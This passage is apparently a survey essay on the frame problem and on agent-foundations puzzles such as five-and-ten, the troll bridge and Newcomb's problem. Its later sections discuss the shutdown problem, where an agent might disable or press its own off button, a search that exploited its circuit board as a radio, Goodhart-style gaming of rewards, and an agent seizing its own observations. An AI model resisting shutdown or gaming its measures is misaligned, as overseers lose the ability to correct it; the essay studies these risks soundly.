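The event calculus suits stories and records in which known events happen at known times. Its drawback for controlling a robot is that the program goes back through every action since the start each time it checks a condition, so the robot slows down the longer it runs. Thielscher (2004), in *FLUX*, found the same problem in GOLOG, the language built on Reiter's successor state axioms. Thielscher's system stores the current state and updates it after each action, as STRIPS did, but the state may be partly unknown.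 For example, a cleaning robot that senses light next to two offices records that at least one of them is occupied, and works out which after taking another reading elsewhere.

### Later action languages

The successors of Gelfond and Lifschitz's language A give the user more ways to describe a domain in a few lines. Language B adds laws about indirect effects and, like A, applies inertia to every fluent. Language C, which builds on McCain and Turner's causal laws, makes inertia optional. In C the user writes

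move(b, l) **causes** on(b, l)

**inertial** on(b, l)

and can leave out the second line for a fluent that changes by itself, such as the level of a leaking tank. C+ extends C with, among other things, fluents that have more than two values.

B has the advantage over C of allowing definitions that refer to themselves, such as "a block is above another if it is on it, or on something that is above it". In C, such a definition could let a fact cause itself, as happened with McCain's seesaw. Language BC combines B's definitions with the optional inertia of C+. *Vladimir Lifschitz*, a publication list from UTCS Artificial Intelligence, dates BC to 2013 and includes a 2014 paper in which mobile robots planned in BC while learning action costs.

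### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use the event calculus to look for errors in a machine's requirements before anyone builds it. *Early Validation of High-level Requirements on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies it to software-controlled machines. The researchers chose it because its statements are close to the way engineers write requirements. For instance, "Pressing the button starts the pump" is nearly an Initiates statement. They run it on s(CASP), a solver that works back from a question, as Prolog does, and needs no grounding. Grounding requires a finite list of time points, so avoiding it lets the researchers reason about continuous time. The solver can also show the full proof behind an answer.

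The method has not yet become routine. In 2024, applying it to the specification of an infusion pump led to problems with large models and with computations that did not finish. *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP* (2026) moves the event calculus to a version of clingo, partly to try to avoid these problems, and lists real specifications like the pump's as future work. *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) continues the work with s(CASP) and starts from a light that someone turns on and off, an example as small as the Yale shooting problem.

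Other researchers combine solvers with language models. *LLM+AL* (2025) pairs language models with action languages and tests the combination on variants of McCarthy's missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Its comparison models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about whether current models need an action language. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) uses the event calculus and a method that learns logic rules from examples. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models as a source of rules.

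These combinations address an old difficulty. Hayes complained that the Yale axioms contained no knowledge about guns, and for decades people had to write all such knowledge by hand. A language model can supply much of it quickly, and the solver then applies inertia without mistakes. However, the solver cannot check whether a rule is true. If the language model omits an effect, the program will produce a complete proof that nothing changed.

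### What came from the puzzles

Most of the techniques in this software came from elsewhere. Reiter wrote the frame default before the Yale shooting problem existed. Negation as failure came from Prolog, and Kowalski and Sergot developed the event calculus for databases. The search methods came from work on satisfiability, and a satisfiability solver can run some answer set programs directly once they are translated into ordinary formulas. *Fages' Theorem and Answer Set Programming* (Babovich, Erdem and Lifschitz, 2000) extended a theorem about when predicate completion can provide that translation. It works for the Yale program because the program's rules always lead from one time to the next and no fact can support itself.

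The puzzles contributed more to how people write descriptions of actions. The Yale shooting problem showed that the direction of an effect rule matters, and the puzzle of the suitcase with two latches showed the same for indirect effects. The Shuttle program depends on both lessons because its model is a direct translation of causal laws from an action language. The Releases condition lets the event calculus handle the Russian turkey puzzle. A programmer who started with Prolog in 1986 would probably have written the Yale story correctly without noticing the danger, but could not have explained why the program worked or when it might fail.

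The puzzle is now used mainly as a sample program. SWI-Prolog's website, for example, has a version of Shanahan's sneezing story, adapted from a 2005 IBM file.

### Is the frame problem solved?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the frame problem describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". This is fair if the technical problem is the one McCarthy and Hayes posed. The Yale program needs two short rules per fluent, however many actions there are, and the correctness theorems establish the kinds of domain in which such methods give the intended answers.

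These solutions depend on a good choice of fluents. Jerry Fodor made this point by defining a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. This effect takes only one line of logic to express, so fridgeons don't make the axioms hard to write. But the assumption that most things stay the same is reasonable only under some descriptions of the world, and solvers can't be used to select a suitable one.

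The larger reservation is that today's leading AI systems use none of these axioms. They learn from data what tends to persist, so the researchers who build them do not need a way to avoid writing frame axioms. McCarthy wanted to solve the frame problem as a step towards machines with common sense, but the systems that have come closest to that goal were built using a different approach.

Language models still have to keep track of what an action leaves unchanged, and they can get it wrong. *ProRAC* (2025) uses a language model to update the description of a state after each action. It reports that the model sometimes changed objects the action had not touched, left objects unchanged that the action should have affected, or missed indirect effects, and it connects these errors to the frame and ramification problems. The comparison describes the mistakes well, but their cause is different.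 Hanks and McDermott's axioms logically allowed a gun to unload itself, and anyone could find the fault by working through a proof. A language model that makes the same mistake has no axiom to correct. Results on the blocks world suggest that training has reduced such errors in newer models.

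## Puzzles and repairs in the theory of embedded agents

In the puzzles about Fred, the stolen car and the suitcase, the axioms describe a gun or a latch, but not the program that draws conclusions from them. In the 2010s, a group of researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI began to study reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. The group formed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Like the logicians of the 1980s, they worked largely through very small puzzles.

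### Agents inside their world

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's research agenda. Before anyone built an agent more intelligent than people, Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of what a reliable agent would do. They took the history of computer chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because a position does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can run the full search, but trees and backtracking became the basic concepts of chess programming. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to find such concepts for intelligence in general. They chose problems that they could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that they thought people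 could not safely leave to AI systems.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), which first appeared as a series of online posts in 2018, later brought several of these problems together. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, affects it only through a controller, and never has to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world and is made of the same material.

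Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent from 2000, resembles Alexei. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant list four open problems for Emmy: how to choose an action, model a world larger than herself, build a more capable successor that keeps her goals, and keep her parts from working against the whole.

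### The five-and-ten problem

The simplest puzzle about Emmy's choices offers an agent a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent wants as much money as possible and knows the text of two programs, its own, A, and that of its world, U. The world pays whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y)

If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the search is long enough, it takes the 5, although one would expect it to find only the sentence with x = 5 and y = 10 and so to take the 10.

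The proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem states that if one can prove □P → P, one can prove P itself. Let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0)

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent eventually finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the 5.
2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10. An implication with a false "if" part is true whatever its "then" part, so the second half of P is true as well.
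4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent knows both programs and can go through these steps itself, so it can prove □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The agent has made no logical error, since P is true. But "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is true only because the agent does not take the 10. Researchers call such a sentence a spurious counterfactual. More thinking does not help, because the agent's choice makes the sentence true.

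Benja Fallenstein first pointed out the danger, according to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The agent's program requires a proof only for taking the 5, but a program without this asymmetry can also fail. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that searches proofs from shortest to longest and takes the better action according to the first one it finds. In this simple world, it takes the 10. But if the world does a long calculation before paying out the 10, the genuine proof must include that calculation. The spurious proof can leave it out, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

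### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov had found a repair in 2011, while working with Vladimir Slepnev on how to write a decision theory as a program. In the version that Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published, the agent can ask an imaginary device whether a sentence is provable. It follows three steps:

1. If it is provable that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
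2. Otherwise, find for each action a provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, I get u".
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Slepnev called the first step "playing chicken with the universe". In the five-and-ten problem, it blocks the spurious sentence. The world's program alone is enough to prove that taking the 10 pays 10. If the proof system could also prove that taking the 10 pays nothing, it could prove that the agent does not take the 10. The first step would then make the agent take it, so the system would have proved something false. Therefore, if the system proves only truths, it cannot prove the spurious sentence, and the agent takes the 10.

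Benson-Tilsen (2014) proved in *UDT with Known Search Order* that a class of simple agents that know their own search order must play chicken, or do something equivalent, to guarantee the best result. These agents check the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and stop at the first one they can prove. The only order that guarantees the best result starts with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. With this order, an agent that could prove it would not take an action could also prove that the action yields this maximum, which has the same effect as playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen still found the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its program.

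*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) describes an agent that collects everything it can prove about its actions and picks the action with the best proven outcome. It needs no separate chicken step, because a spurious low payoff cannot displace a higher one that it has also proved.

Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. They evaluate an action by calculating what to expect given that they take it, and this calculation divides zero by zero if the action has probability zero. One remedy is to force the agent to try every action occasionally at random. Demski and Garrabrant object with the example of a security guard whose employer can read the guard's program. A rare random theft may go unpunished, because the employer could not have predicted it or treats it as a one-off. An agent that learned from such thefts would conclude that stealing is profitable, although an employer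 would never hire a guard whose policy was to steal.

### The troll bridge

Another proposal was to tell spurious counterfactuals from real ones by the length of their proofs. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, one action yields 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and nothing otherwise. An agent that plays chicken can prove that this action would yield nothing but cannot prove that it would yield 10, so the criterion wrongly treats the first counterfactual as the real one.

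*Troll Bridge*, a post about results by Sam Eisenstat, turns this example into a story. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge, at a cost of 10 to the agent, if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays put in case of a tie. It reasons as follows:

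1. Suppose it is provable that crossing costs 10, and suppose that I cross anyway.
2. I cross only if I have proved some better payoff for crossing. I have then proved two different payoffs for an action I take, which is possible only if PA is inconsistent.
3. So the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does cost 10.
4. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing costs 10, crossing costs 10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

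The agent refuses to cross. This is defensible for an agent that relies on proof, since it cannot prove that PA is consistent. But it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain of an explosion.

The mistake is more obvious when the agent reasons with probabilities. In this version, the agent takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, and the troll punishes only crossings made for that reason. The same argument convinces the agent that crossing would be punished. It will therefore refuse to cross for a gain of 10 even if the explosion would mean a loss of only 0.000001, however unlikely it thinks an inconsistency is. Random exploration does not help if the troll also punishes random crossings. One kind of learning agent may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing.

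*Troll Bridge* describes the result as a catch-22. Agents need the chicken rule to avoid being misled by spurious proofs in ordinary problems, but with it they are misled by the proof about the troll. Possible responses include developing a full theory of what would follow if a program gave a different output, and accepting that this puzzle is too hard.

### From Newcomb's problem to counterfactual mugging

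Philosophers were revising theories of choice in response to puzzles long before MIRI took up the subject. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, you may take both of two boxes or only the second. A predictor has put $1,000 in the first box. It has also put $1,000,000 in the second if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome an agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000. Yet the boxes are already full or empty when the agent chooses, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Philosophers who found that argument convincing developed causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes.

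The smoking lesion is a puzzle aimed at evidential decision theory. A lesion makes people likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Under evidential decision theory, a person who enjoys smoking should abstain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Causal decision theory permits smoking, because abstaining does not remove the lesion. *Troll Bridge* likens its agent to the person who abstains, since both reject an action because it would be a sign of something wrong inside them.

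In 1984 Ellery Eells defended the evidential theory by arguing that people who know themselves well enough learn nothing new about the lesion from their choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, designed a blackmail case that this defence does not cover. An investor faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the investor perfectly, asks it for $100 million in exactly two circumstances: there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and it will not. Given the message, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential investor pays. The average losses follow from the set-up:

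| Investor | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays if asked | gets the message, loses $100 million | no message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| refuses if asked | no message, loses nothing | gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An agent that follows causal decision theory does not pay here, but it does badly in other cases. Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the other program cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. But the programs are identical and must choose alike, so each gets 1, when both would have got 2 by cooperating.

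A second blackmail case exploits the causal theory more directly. A researcher releases a virus only if sure that the victim will pay $100 million to prevent $150 million of damage. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than the damage, so a causal reasoner pays and therefore becomes a target. The researcher would not release the virus against someone certain to refuse.

Nesov's counterfactual mugging, from 2009, is a puzzle for any theory that evaluates actions only after accounting for what the agent has observed. A trustworthy predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for money. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you a much larger sum, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen the coin land tails, both the evidential and the causal theory recommend keeping your money, even though anyone would want, before the toss, to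 be someone who pays.

Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent card game with no coin or mugger. Alice receives a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, and she then loses $1, which makes her average loss 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents each time.

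The next revision had the agent choose a policy, a rule for responding to every possible observation, instead of a single action. This handles the card game, the mugging and the virus. Soares and Fallenstein then changed the blackmail story so that the researcher works from a copy of the victim's original program. A causal reasoner that chooses policies still pays, because it treats the copy's behaviour as independent of its own. To fix this, the agent should consider what would follow if its algorithm gave a certain answer wherever someone runs or predicts that algorithm.

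Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), also from 2009, contains both ideas. An agent that follows it cooperates with its copy and refuses the blackmailers. But the theory lacks a satisfactory account of what would follow if a known algorithm gave a different answer, which is the question the five-and-ten agent gets wrong. UDT also assumes that the agent can foresee every possibility when it chooses its policy, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do.

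### Logical induction

Part of the difficulty is that standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logic. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that fact, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. An agent that knows its own program must likewise be certain of what it will do.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) began with a list of requirements instead of a puzzle. It collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner with limited time to think. For example, the reasoner should use a computable method, assign a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a digit of π that it cannot work out, and expect its later opinions to be better than its present ones.

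The logical induction criterion treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means that anyone may buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a logical inductor as a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit, where exploiting them means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

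For example, the criterion rules out a reasoner that keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for digits it cannot predict. A trader could sell a share in each such sentence and would pay out $1 about one time in ten. It would gain 10 cents a share on average, so its total profit could grow without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their construction uses the fact that, for any trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. Each day the algorithm combines a larger set of traders into one and sets prices at which the combined trader would not trade. They designed the algorithm to meet only two of the requirements, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten others follow as theorems.

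Some of the theorems concern questions that logic alone cannot settle. A logical inductor based on PA comes to trust that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than any computable length, but it never becomes certain that PA is consistent. If an efficient method can list programs that eventually stop, the inductor also learns to recognize that they stop, even when they take extremely long to run.

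Five of the requirements listed in *Logical Induction* remained unmet or unresolved. One is that a reasoner become certain of a general law as it sees all its instances, which no computable method can do while being consistent in the limit. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it does not decide what is worth thinking about. It was unclear whether it gives sensible answers about impossible suppositions, and whether it gives old evidence proper weight when a new theory explains it. Most of the guarantees hold only in the long run.

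The question about impossible suppositions soon led back to the earlier puzzle. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between 5 and 10. The agent is not guaranteed to take the 10, because it observes only the results of actions it takes. If it never takes the 10, a trader who bets that the 10 would pay nothing never loses money. The other obstacle was that nobody knew how to make such an agent updateless about the results of computations, in the way that UDT is updateless about observations.

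### Work in 2025 and 2026

Löb's theorem also creates a problem for an agent that wants to build a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve a successor only after proving that it will act well. If the successor also acts on proofs in the same logical system, then to trust it in general, the agent must prove □P → P for every sentence P on which the successor might act. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for sentences it can already prove, so it cannot approve a successor whose proofs it has not worked through. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions, but none that worked for agents using probabilities.

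Stuart Armstrong noted in the same year that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, though he gave no positive result. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up the problem from there and sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time, for several versions of UDT. A June 2026 post on the safety of AI systems that keep learning also links to the 2013 work.

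By then, people outside MIRI were also working on the subject. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher since 2022, leaves decision theory to others and asks what optimization and agency are. He tests definitions on a standing collection of examples, such as a ball rolling down a hill, biological evolution, and a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle.

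Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google, with Hutter as a co-author, extended AIXI to agents inside their world in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). These agents predict both their own actions and their observations. The hard part is making sure that the possibilities an agent considers include the real world, which contains other agents trying to predict that agent. The paper solves this with reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same device.

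An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it can rationally cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues do not have to assume this similarity, because their agents give more weight to simpler worlds, and a world in which two agents run similar programs has a shorter description than one in which they differ. Their theory is close to evidential decision theory, which the smoking lesion problem was meant to refute.

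## Arguments for and against studying agency through puzzles

Researchers disagree about whether puzzles such as the five-and-ten problem will help anyone make AI systems safe. MIRI called this work "highly reliable agent designs", though the more common name now is agent foundations. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, sorted the published arguments for it into four, according to what people hope to get from it:

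- Incidental utility: the research produces something of value for safety.
- Deconfusion: it makes people less confused about what agents are and how they reason.
- Precise specification: it leads to a theory so exact that people can build an agent from it.
- Prediction: it leads to a theory so exact that people can predict what any agent will do, however someone built it.

The argument from incidental utility is the only one that leaves open how this research compares with other work. Each of the other arguments comes with the claim that advanced AI cannot be aligned (made to do what people want) without this research.

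Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, has defended decision theory as incidentally useful, arguing that it helps people understand how flawed decision-making might cause an AI system to fail. He has also given the main argument against such research, which is that it may make AI more capable faster than it makes AI safer. He cited this as a reason for giving up decision theory himself.

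### Small problems and confused concepts

Advocates of deconfusion expect people to find coherent ways to reason about agency, as they did with infinity and electromagnetism after once being thoroughly confused about them. They compare aligning AI without the right concepts to building a Moon rocket without calculus. In a passage that Rice and Manheim quote, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI says the main benefit comes from posing problems "crisply enough so that people can see they are open".

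The shutdown problem, which Soares and Fallenstein include in their agenda, is a small case that exposes a conflict much harder to notice in a large system with thousands of other design decisions. The task is to give an agent preferences under which it shuts down when someone presses a button, but never tries to cause or prevent the pressing. Suppose the agent values finishing its work at 10. It gains by disabling the button if it values being shut down at 0, and by pressing the button itself if it values being shut down at 12. Stuart Armstrong proposed making the agent indifferent, which in this example means setting the value of shutdown at 10. The agent then has no reason to interfere, but also no reason to keep the button working. Soares and Fallenstein consider the technique only a partial solution.

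Soares and Fallenstein also argue that testing cannot replace this kind of analysis. They describe a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, that was meant to design an oscillator. Instead, it used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. The example also raises a problem for puzzles, because a puzzle includes only the features its author thought relevant. An agent that behaves well in the shutdown problem on paper could still get around the button in a way the problem leaves out.

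Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, answered the argument from deconfusion by arguing that machine learning research also clears up confusion, so idealized agents may not be the best place to start. Rohin Shah objected that an imprecise theory supports only conclusions close to the theory itself. A clearer idea of agency is several steps away from a safe AI system, too far for an imprecise theory to be reliable.

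### Definitions that hold up under pressure

Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, explains why rough concepts may not be enough. If people label outcomes as good or bad and train an AI to bring about the good ones, they reward outcomes that look good to them, whether or not they are good. In everyday life, what looks good usually is good, but a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes for the measure (Goodhart's law). In Wentworth's example, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it makes produces tiny, useless ones. When the planners reward weight instead, it produces useless lumps of steel.

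Wentworth argues that some definitions hold up under such pressure, and calls them "True Names". The example is a device that must not leak a secret by radio. An engineer might require the radio signal to have zero correlation with the secret. But suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1, all equally likely, and the device transmits the secret's square. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows the secret. If the engineer instead requires zero mutual information, the signal and the secret must be statistically independent, so an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the secret from the signal, however clever the method.

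Wentworth concedes that people can succeed without such definitions. Markets solved the problem of bad nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. But people have also got markets and encryption badly wrong because they did not know which parts mattered. For a definition to count as a True Name, Wentworth requires proof, "both empirically and mathematically", that whatever fits it has the properties one expects. Most results about embedded agents have met only the mathematical requirement.

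Agency may have no such definition. Shah expects MIRI's theories to remain imprecise, and Paul Christiano, who also works on alignment, has suggested that good reasoning may be messy in its details. But Demski expects people will eventually be able to build agents "from the ground up". Building them this way would require a theory that covers at least one advanced agent, whereas prediction requires a theory that covers all of them. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for prediction, though Wentworth did.

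The difference between the two aims matters in practice because developers train today's leading AI systems instead of specifying how they reason. A theory for building one well-understood agent would help only if someone built that agent in place of the trained systems. A theory that predicts any agent would apply to the trained systems directly but is much harder to find.

### Dewey's doubts

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained why he doubted the research would be useful. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfactory accounts of how an AI system should reason. But according to Rice and Manheim, he pointed out that AIXI, though precise, does not seem to have been applicable to real systems. He thought other theories of this kind might be too demanding to use in practice.

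Dewey thought a mature theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place, and about a 10% chance given the alternatives. The alternative he found most promising was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy, but few AI researchers outside MIRI supported the research, and he took that as evidence against it. He still wanted some of the work to continue, partly because hardly anyone else would fund it.

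Nate Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better examples of useful theory. He compared the mistakes he feared to a small early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. This is a good argument for getting foundations right early, but it does not show that puzzles about idealized agents reveal which early decisions will matter.

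### Whether the theory needs experiments

*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. It studies something in the real world, but almost entirely by mathematical or philosophical methods. Altair finds it hard even to imagine a relevant experiment, because powerful agents do not exist yet, building one to study would be too dangerous, and existing AI models do not show the behaviour Altair wants to understand. Altair compares the field to computability theory. Turing did not need experiments for his 1936 paper, and researchers worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

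An anonymous critic replied that people need experiments to find out whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything real. Researchers can already study two kinds of partial agent, humans and current AI models. If a theory of agency applies to neither, the critic argued, there is little reason to trust it about the first very powerful systems. The critic quoted Soares's own expectation that the first artificial minds will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" without a clearly separate goal. The critic also suspected a selection effect, since people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest. Computability may be unusual in having such a neat definition.

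Another commenter, aysja, listed concepts that came largely from thought, including information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity, and added that most experiments also produce nothing useful. The critic replied that scientists then tested and corrected those ideas. Altair explained that "experiments" had not meant all contact with reality. Altair would look for ways to apply a theory once it made strong claims, but after more than three years there was no such theory yet.

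This is a reasonable answer from one researcher at an early stage. It is less reassuring about the field, because MIRI published its agenda in 2014. Nate Showell, who compared agent foundations to string theory, asked for testable predictions about current or near-future systems. One commenter in the discussion of *Agent foundations* offered an example. The commenter had predicted that language models would approximate the idealized prediction method behind AIXI reasonably well without special training, and reported that they apparently do. The commenter called the evidence very loose, and it concerns prediction rather than the puzzles about choice.

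The critic had quoted Ngo against the search for a simple theory of rationality, but Ngo wrote in the same discussion that he had since come close to endorsing that search. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a post from June 2026, argues that the field's progress has not made its goal feel any closer, but that nobody has a principled proof that the goal is out of reach.

### Who decides the right answer

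People in these debates mostly take their analogies from physics, chess and computing. The frame problem is a closer match, because researchers working on it also tested formal theories of action on tiny scenarios, and more is known about how that work turned out.

In both fields, researchers rely on their own sense of the right answer. Nearly everyone agrees that Fred dies in the Yale story, but philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of 1,071 philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Among 48 specialists in decision theory, 73% favoured both boxes and 21% favoured one. One writer, who reported these figures in a post to an online community interested in AI alignment, considers the specialists "astonishingly wrong".

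The two sides judge rationality by different standards. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that taking one box is rational, because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Schwarz considers taking one box irrational, because taking both is guaranteed to yield $1,000 more. Both sides agree that people who take one box usually end up richer, so another puzzle of the same kind is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

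However, some puzzles about agents have undisputed answers. Nobody thinks that the agent in the five-and-ten problem should take the 5, for example. Some puzzles about defaults are also disputed. Experts on inheritance never agreed about George, the marine chaplain, possibly because the puzzle was missing premises. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, similarly attributes 57 years of disagreement about Newcomb's problem to a failure to describe it concretely.

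Neal lists 13 conditions that a real version would have to meet. The predictor does not need to be very accurate. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000 and an accuracy of R, evidential decision theory recommends one box whenever

1,000,000 × R > 1,000,000 × (1 − R) + 1,000,

which means whenever R is above 50.05%. A predictor could achieve that with ordinary statistics, and Neal thinks it is then clearly right to take both boxes. Near-perfect prediction, by contrast, would require simulating the participant's thoughts. Participants could not tell whether they were the real person or the simulation, and a choice made in the simulation does cause the money to be in the box. Neal therefore recommends taking one box in that case, and concludes that causal decision theory is right in both.

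These details help by separating two situations that people might confuse. But they probably won't end the dispute, because someone who accepts evidential decision theory can apply it to the statistical predictor and still take one box.

### What a counterexample refutes

The Yale shooting problem refuted one way of writing inertia, not nonmonotonic logic as a whole, since Reiter's frame default works with one-way effect rules. The five-and-ten problem likewise reveals a flaw in only one kind of proof-searching agent, since others, such as those that play chicken, take the 10.

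The faults are also alike, because in both cases a classical implication is too weak to express what its author meant by "if". The Yale axioms let a reasoner use an implication in reverse, and the five-and-ten agent relies on one that is true only because its "if" part is false.

Reiter's successor state axioms and the one-way rules solved the Yale problem and every other problem in a well-defined class, but the chicken rule fails on the troll bridge problem, which affects agents that reason with probabilities as well as agents that rely on proofs. Because the same argument defeats both kinds of agent, the fault may lie in how people think about counterfactuals, not just in one way of writing them down.

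Research on counterfactuals still resembles the example-based method that Sandewall criticized. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that what an agent expects if it were to take an action should equal what it expects given that it takes that action. Demski argues that someone could offer an agent that violates this rule a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. Demski thinks this approach has a high chance of basically solving the problem, and asks readers for decision problems that show what is still wrong. The argument from bets gives the proposal a general justification, which many early repairs to the Yale problem lacked.

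### A standard to prove theorems against

Researchers on the frame problem escaped the cycle of counterexamples partly by defining the right answers independently of any logic, as Sandewall did with intended models and Gelfond and Lifschitz did with state diagrams. Soares and Fallenstein asked for something similar for agents, a formula that identifies the best action given a description of an environment, an agent inside it and a set of preferences.

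Parts of such a standard exist. The logical induction criterion defines good reasoning before anyone chooses an algorithm, and researchers have proved theorems from it. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a score for how well an agent collects reward across many environments. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that this score treats the agent as separate from its environment, and that an agent could score well by seizing control of its own observations.

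The diagram for the Yale story has an entry for every action in every state, so it shows what would happen if someone fired the gun at a moment when nobody does. An embedded agent's choices are harder to represent, because its program is part of its world and determines which action it takes. In the five-and-ten problem, if the program takes the $5, no run of that world shows what would happen if it took the $10. Replacing the program with another and running the world again gives a clear answer in this problem. But if the world also contains copies or predictions of the agent, someone has to decide which of them to replace.

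Soares and Fallenstein point out that in the prisoner's dilemma between copies, it is unclear whether a program counts as a copy if it is written in a different programming language or makes the same choice only 98% of the time. Kartha proved that three solutions to the frame problem agree on every case in a common formal language. Nobody can prove the same for decision theories until there is an agreed answer about what counts as a copy.

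### Usable results

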